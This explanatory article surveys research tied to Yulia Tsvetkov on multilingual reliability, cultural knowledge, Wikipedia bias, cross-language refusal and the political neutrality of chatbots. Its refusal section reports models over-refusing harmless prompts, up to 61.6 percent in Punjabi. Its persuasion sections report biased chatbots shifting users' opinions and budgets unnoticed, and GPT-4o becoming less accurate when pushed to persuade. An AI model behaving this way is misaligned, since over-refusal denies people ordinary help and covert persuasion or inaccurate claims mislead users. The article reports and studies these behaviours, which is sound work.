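They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, a smaller model built for many languages, on machine-translated questions in 26 languages. Seven were low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training. All seven are South Asian (Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada), so the results may not apply to African languages, for instance.

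The main measure is the percentage of questions on which the model either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. The table shows how the choice of feedback language affected this percentage on questions of encyclopedic knowledge.

| Language of the feedback | Aya-13B, high-resource | Aya-13B, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
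| Same as the question | 51.2 | 55.1 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| English | 61.1 | 59.9 | 78.9 | 61.7 |
| Three random languages | 54.0 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| Three related languages | 63.1 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

Related languages clearly helped speakers of low-resource languages, and random ones helped much less. The researchers compared their method with nine existing ones, including one in which the model states its confidence as a number. In low-resource languages, Aya gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, which made that method useless.

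Feng and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9.2 percent over the best existing method. For GPT-4 on the encyclopedic questions, this meant that the share of correct decisions rose from about 62 to 68 percent, so the model still made the wrong decision on nearly a third of questions. On common-sense questions the gain was under two points. The method also had the lowest Gini coefficient in their fairness comparison, 0.028 against 0.032 for the best existing method.

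Choosing languages by shared culture worked even better. In a separate comparison, it raised accuracy in low-resource languages from 44.3 to 53.2 percent and roughly halved the Gini coefficient. Having Aya write the feedback on GPT-4's answers also raised accuracy, from 67.8 to 71.5 percent. But the method needs five model responses for each question instead of one, and the languages most closely related to Telugu may also be expensive to tokenize. The added reliability would therefore increase costs for speakers who already pay more than others.

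Newer models still rarely abstain. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026), a study Tsvetkov did not work on, tested five models in 203 languages. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. The researchers explicitly allowed the models to decline tasks they could not do reliably. On tasks such as translation and writing code, the models' attempt rates were usually above 94 percent, but they were right much less often. Some errors may come from the prompts, which were machine-translated. The models also gave unreliable accounts of their own abilities. When the researchers asked Llama 4 Maverick in 20 different wordings which languages it supported, it listed anywhere from 1 to 183.

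### Knowledge of other cultures

In the abstention study, the gap between high- and low-resource languages was widest for subjects such as American and European history and narrowest for subjects such as physics. The questions were translated from English, so they couldn't measure a model's knowledge of its users' own cultures.

*CulturalBench* (2024), which Tsvetkov co-authored, tests this more directly. Its 1,696 questions cover 17 topics, from food to greetings, across 45 regions, and five people checked each question. On the harder version, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 61.4 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Models had particular trouble with questions that have several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually eat with, because the models tended to settle on one answer. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o1, so the score is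 weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

### One life in three languages

Tsvetkov's group has also studied how texts in different languages portray the same people. Wikipedia suits this work because it has parallel articles in many languages and developers use it to train language models. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), Park, Yan and colleagues, with Tsvetkov as senior author, compared biographies in English, Spanish and Russian.

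Their method, contextual affective analysis, scores what a verb implies about a person: how strong they seem relative to others (power), how active and in control they seem (agency), and how the writer appears to feel about them (sentiment). In "The firefighter rescued the boy," the firefighter has more power than the boy, high agency, and probably the writer's approval.

The British authorities prosecuted the mathematician Alan Turing in 1952 for being gay, and he then underwent hormone injections, a form of chemical castration. English Wikipedia said that he "accepted" the injections, Spanish Wikipedia that he "chose" them, and Russian Wikipedia that he "preferred" them. "Accepted" implies low agency, because it suggests that he had little control. "Chose" and "preferred" imply high agency, and "preferred" can even suggest that the treatment was a good thing. High agency here makes a punishment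 look like a free decision.

To build a system that scores verbs automatically, the researchers took 300 common verbs in each language and found three typical sentences for each. Three annotators rated every sentence, and the researchers converted each rating to −1, 0 or 1 and averaged them. They labeled averages of 0.35 or more positive, −0.35 or less negative, and anything in between neutral. For example, a sentence that one annotator rates as high agency and two rate as moderate averages 0.33 and is neutral, but a second high rating would raise the average to 0.67 and make the label positive. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the labels for new sentences.

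Translating the English ratings would have been cheaper but much less accurate. For verbs that appeared in both languages, the translated agency score was wrong for 51 percent of the Russian verbs and 48 percent of the Spanish ones.

The researchers ran the classifier on the biographies of 1,340 LGBT people and matched each person with a non-LGBT person who had similar Wikipedia categories, such as the same nationality and profession. The LGBT people scored significantly higher than their matches on all three measures in English and significantly lower on all three in Russian. Their Spanish scores were also lower, but only the difference in agency was statistically significant. Park and colleagues point out that these results fit surveys of public attitudes, which ranked the United States 21st and Russia 120th of 174 countries for acceptance of LGBT people.

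The classifier makes too many mistakes to settle the matter, scoring about 42 to 52 out of 100 on a scale that combines precision and recall. An accurate account of persecution can also produce low scores for power and agency. The Russian article on the AIDS activist Cleve Jones recounts threats against him and an attempt on his life after he announced on television that he was HIV-positive. The English article left these out and described his projects. The classifier gave the Russian passage low scores, but a reader could reasonably think the English article was the incomplete one. This example supports the authors' recommendation to use the method to find articles that people should then read for themselves.

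### Refusing harmful requests

The recent evidence on refusal comes from studies that Tsvetkov did not co-author. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small, older open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in a middle group, and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. In low-resource languages, the best model refused 70.3 percent and the worst refused 28.8 percent.

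Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) found in *CultureGuard*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, that most of the open models they tested gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. Google's Gemma 2 models, however, were about as safe in other languages as in English.

Most safety training is in English, so it matters how far that training carries over to other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained two sizes of the open model Llama to refuse harmful requests and tested them in 12 European languages. After English-only training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 9.1 percent of the requests in the six lower-resource languages. After training in all 12 languages, the figure was 0.8 percent. They conclude that English alone is not enough, but the smaller model did better after English-only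 training (3.3 percent) than after training in all 12 languages (6.0 percent). The 12-language training set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the larger model's improvement may partly reflect the extra examples.

Translation alone doesn't adapt examples to local circumstances. Joshi and colleagues rewrote English safety examples to suit each culture before translating them, then used the results to train a guard model, a separate system that checks messages for harmful content. Adapting the examples raised the model's average score across eight tests only slightly, from 81.7 with plain translations to 82.8.

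*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests model safety in ten African languages and English, using prompts based on situations in African countries and checked by native speakers. When models failed to help with harmful requests, it was often because their replies were too poorly written to be useful, rather than because they refused. Counting every unhelpful reply as a refusal would therefore make the models look safer than they are. The protection that comes from poor language skills will also disappear as models improve, unless they learn to refuse. The researchers found that further training on their examples could substantially improve safety.

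Refusing harmless requests is also a failure, because it denies people ordinary help. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, found that one small Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22 to 33 percent in most languages, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the least often.

*HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found few refusals. GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of questions overall and 2 percent of those in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent, or about two of 3,600 questions. Low refusal rates help patients only if the answers are correct, which refusal counts don't measure.

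## Views on political neutrality, research ethics and oversight

A chatbot's political slant matters most if it changes what people think or do. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in two experiments with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Tsvetkov was one of the nine authors, and the team presented the work at ACL in July 2025.

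Each participant talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be biased. According to the news site GeekWire, the researchers told one version to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat" and another as a "radical right U.S. Republican". They kept the third neutral. As a check, they gave all three the political compass test. The neutral version declined to take a side on 76 percent of the statements, the conservative one on 6 percent and the liberal one on none.

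### What biased chatbots did to opinions and budgets

In the first experiment, participants gave their opinions on two obscure issues, asked the chatbot about them, and then gave their opinions again on a seven-point scale. Liberals usually support one (such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts imports of environmentally dangerous plants and animals) and conservatives the other (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage).

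On the conservative issues, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved further toward support than Democrats who used the neutral one. Their odds of a larger move in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high (regression coefficient 0.98). The liberal chatbot cut the odds of such a move by more than half among both Democrats and Republicans. On the liberal issues, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal chatbot made no detectable difference, because the neutral version had already made people more favourable to those issues and left little room for further movement.

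In the second experiment, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed their budget to the chatbot, discussed it, and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
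|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

These were the largest changes in the budget experiment. Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that people moved even further when the chatbot shared their politics, but their own results seem to conflict with this. For example, Republicans who used the conservative chatbot showed no significant change on the conservative issues.

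Just over half of the people who talked to a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't notice it. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed somewhat harder to sway. Fisher told GeekWire that AI education "could be a robust way to mitigate these effects". The evidence for that is thin because participants rated their own knowledge, the clearest effect appeared only among Democrats on the conservative issues, and people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways. The paper presents the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

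The experiments measured only immediate effects and used one old model in an extreme political role. They show that a strong bias can sway people, but provide little evidence about the milder lean of an ordinary chatbot. An experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues in early 2024 comes closer to normal use. According to Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, the researchers had models discuss politics and share their "own subjective thoughts" without instructing the models to persuade anyone. Participants became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

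Two much larger studies appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the first, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot campaigning for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris supporters moved almost four points toward Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. The effects were weaker but still visible a month later, and few people changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved people about ten points toward the candidate they liked less.

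*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the *Science* study, which tested 19 models on 707 issues in the United Kingdom. The study collected about 77,000 responses. A summary of the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, puts the number of participants at 42,357. A conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than tailoring but made them less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

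These studies make it much harder to dismiss the smaller experiments as a fluke. But the chatbots tried to persuade people recruited to talk to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long political conversations.

### Why full neutrality may be out of reach

Making chatbots neutral looks like the obvious remedy. In a paper for a 2025 machine learning conference, Tsvetkov and eleven co-authors argue that nobody can fully do it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why it is unattainable:

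- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.
- Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.
- Models learn from biased text and human feedback, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

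These reasons are not equally strong. The first three are about the concept of neutrality, so better technology would not remove them. The fourth shows only that neutrality is hard to check. The last describes an engineering problem that has not yet been solved, which does not show that neutrality is impossible. The authors also concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance.

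They also don't think neutrality is always desirable. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it makes sense when nobody can be sure which view is right. But some users want a chatbot with opinions, companies have free speech rights, and a list of every viewpoint can overwhelm readers or include misinformation. They still think developers should try to get closer to neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to do so: four for single answers, three for a whole system, and one for all the systems on the market.

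| Technique | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Frustrates users and may withhold facts they need, such as their legal rights |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead of an answer | Can confuse users, and the facts it picks may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, answers get long, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
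| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Prevents personalized answers, and each answer may still be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts each user's own leaning | Can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes its general leanings | The leanings remain |
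| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers, more room for unsafe systems, and little benefit unless users know the leanings |

Reflective neutrality is neutral only in a very loose sense, because a chatbot agreeing with everybody is closer to flattery than to neutrality. In their own comparison, the authors do not credit it with fairness.

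The researchers tested how four models handled different kinds of questions. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69 percent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers thought it should not hedge. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed on 75 percent of it. GPT-4o's result also differs greatly from the *Washington Post*'s 2026 result for GPT-5.5, whose much shorter answers were mostly one-sided.

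The authors' most concrete proposal is a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's leanings on several dimensions and where they might come from. In their earlier experiments, noticing the bias made no detectable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that a label would protect people. A later experiment is more encouraging. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, which the model tried to correct. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, after a strong warning that the model was biased against the participant's party.

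This is better evidence about labels than the earlier result, because DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly chose who saw the warning and showed it before the conversation. But most of the persuasive effect remained, and the warning made people resist a chatbot defending the consensus among economists, so a label could weaken good arguments along with bad ones. The experiment also didn't test labels that tell people the chatbot shares their politics.

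### Neutrality as equal approval

The strongest challenge to the argument that political neutrality is impossible comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which defines neutrality differently. The researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer. An answer is neutral if it wins as much approval as possible while keeping the two sides' approval as equal as possible.

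The researchers first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores. Suppose answer A gets 80 percent approval from one side and 35 from the other, B gets 64 and 61, and C gets 40 from both. They discard C, even though it has no gap, because both sides prefer B. They then choose B over A because its gap is 3 points instead of 45.

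The team tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, with 1,600 AI answers and 7,434 participants. Every issue had an answer that both sides rated highly. A balanced format won most often, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging the disagreement. Average approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent between the sides, and was less than 10 percent below approval of answers that took the participant's side. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives on average, while Grok's did not.

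This definition avoids the problem of the missing midpoint because it compares people's reactions and needs no neutral place on the political spectrum. It still depends on values, because someone has to decide which groups count as sides, and giving them equal weight is a moral choice. Stray and colleagues defend that choice openly with arguments from political philosophy. The two camps disagree mainly about whether to call the result neutrality, since the winning format is very close to reasonable pluralism. The new study's main advance is a way to measure how well an answer does.

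Approval could also reward pleasing but wrong answers. Stray replies that people who care about accuracy will reject answers with missing evidence or bad logic. That assumes they can spot the faults, which the British experiments give some reason to doubt. Stray argues more convincingly that a chatbot trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, so a change of opinion doesn't prove that a chatbot is biased. By this reasoning, the changed budgets in the mayor experiment are worrying because the researchers had told the chatbot which side to take, and participants didn't know.

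A model can also look neutral by giving empty answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives two examples, a short encyclopedia-style reply with almost no content and a long list of facts with no assessment. Its evaluation therefore scores helpfulness as well as neutrality, which would penalize much of what the position paper calls avoidance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which senior experts set separate standards for factual questions, loaded questions and requests to argue one side, and the final verdict is only ever "approximate neutrality".

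### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government has made neutrality a condition of its contracts for language models. President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. The Office of Management and Budget explained how agencies should apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The language models they buy must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the principles to its contracts in May 2026.

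The order illustrates the position paper's claim that defining neutrality involves taking a position. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it targets, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Many Americans would regard that choice as partisan. The ban on intentional bias also does little about the unintentional bias that Feng and colleagues traced to training text.

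In practice, the rules mostly require disclosure. Vendors must supply a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the instructions developers give the model and the results of bias tests. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, and it is more achievable than neutrality. An agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

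Tsvetkov's most recent policy recommendations take the same approach to disclosure. In *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, she and her co-authors urge policymakers and developers to encourage transparency and research across disciplines. The position paper adds that companies may not regulate themselves well enough, but warns that government limits on their systems' output could violate the First Amendment.

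### Reviewing the ethics of research

By May 2022, Tsvetkov was co-chair of the ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs ACL and other conferences. The committee was trying to write common guidelines for reviewers, and she told Stanford that even its three chairs often could not agree on issues such as checklists and whether ethical standards differ between cultures.

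Tsvetkov thought the biggest problem was that nobody trains reviewers to judge ethics. They flag harmless papers, miss troubling ones, and struggle to tell an ethical fault from a scientific one. Potts, the interviewer, gave the example of a paper that relies on a false assumption about gender. Tsvetkov agreed that a reviewer might call the paper scientifically sound and pass it to an ethics reviewer, even though the false assumption is a scientific mistake.

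Tsvetkov and Potts also agreed that researchers who take on sensitive topics get the most scrutiny, while a careless paper on an ordinary technical subject can slip through. Tsvetkov said that reviewers had reacted very emotionally to a funding proposal of theirs and turned it down. Her other example was Delphi, a system built to make moral judgments, whose creators faced fierce criticism online. In her view, language models already make such judgments implicitly, so it is better to study them openly. These are the impressions of two experienced reviewers who both had personal reasons to feel this way. Potts suggested testing the idea by taking a random sample of papers that nobody had flagged and checking how many should have been.

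Tsvetkov's own remedy is a homework assignment in her course on computational ethics. She picks papers that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, flagged for ethics review and then accepted, and she hides their sections on ethical issues. Students read the reviewing guidelines, write their own reviews, and get feedback. Afterwards they can see the real reviews and the authors' replies. She also includes her own papers with her name removed. Students have found problems that remained after the official review, and she estimated that each class produces 30 or 40 new ethics reviewers. She acknowledged that the course attracts people who already care about ethics, so the assignment doesn't reach those most likely to overlook a problem.

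Tsvetkov was sceptical of checklists because authors can fill them in "bureaucratically" without thinking about whom their work might affect. Her decisions about releasing data show the judgment she prefers. Her group published neither the child welfare notes nor any examples from them. But for research on Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine, she was willing to stretch a website's terms of service a little so that others could study the material. She also warned against expecting perfection, since a problem with an easy, perfect solution would no longer need research.

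### Oversight and the dangers of language models

Tsvetkov's fullest remarks on oversight come from the same interview, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Potts asked whether institutional review boards, which universities use to protect research participants, should oversee the creation of large language models. She said no, because the boards would burden academics, who could not afford to train such models anyway, and would not cover the companies building them. She listed concerns about privacy, bias, energy use and unequal access, but did not think a review board was the right body to deal with them.

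That is a good argument against using university boards, but not against other kinds of oversight. When Potts suggested a specialized board for language models, Tsvetkov opposed that too, saying she did not want policies that would restrict research. Potts then said he had heard that these models were the most dangerous thing in the field. "I don't think so," she replied. She was more concerned that companies were using them for publicity while giving outside researchers no access to the models or their data.

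She thought two technical problems were more urgent. The first is interpretability, or understanding why a model produces a particular output. Developers can't test a model in every situation, so they also need to know how it reaches its answers. She thought this was very difficult because a full explanation would have to trace an answer back through the training data, which is enormous and often secret. The second is control. She wanted a separate component that could impose new limits on what a model writes, so that developers could fix a newly discovered fault without retraining the model.

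Public policy has a larger role in her later work. The 2025 position paper discusses government rules on transparency and competition, and treats political influence on users as a serious risk. This does not necessarily mean that she has changed her mind, since rules for commercial products differ from limits on research and she wrote the paper with eleven others. The interview, the position paper and the summary of the policy brief contain no view on catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of very advanced systems.
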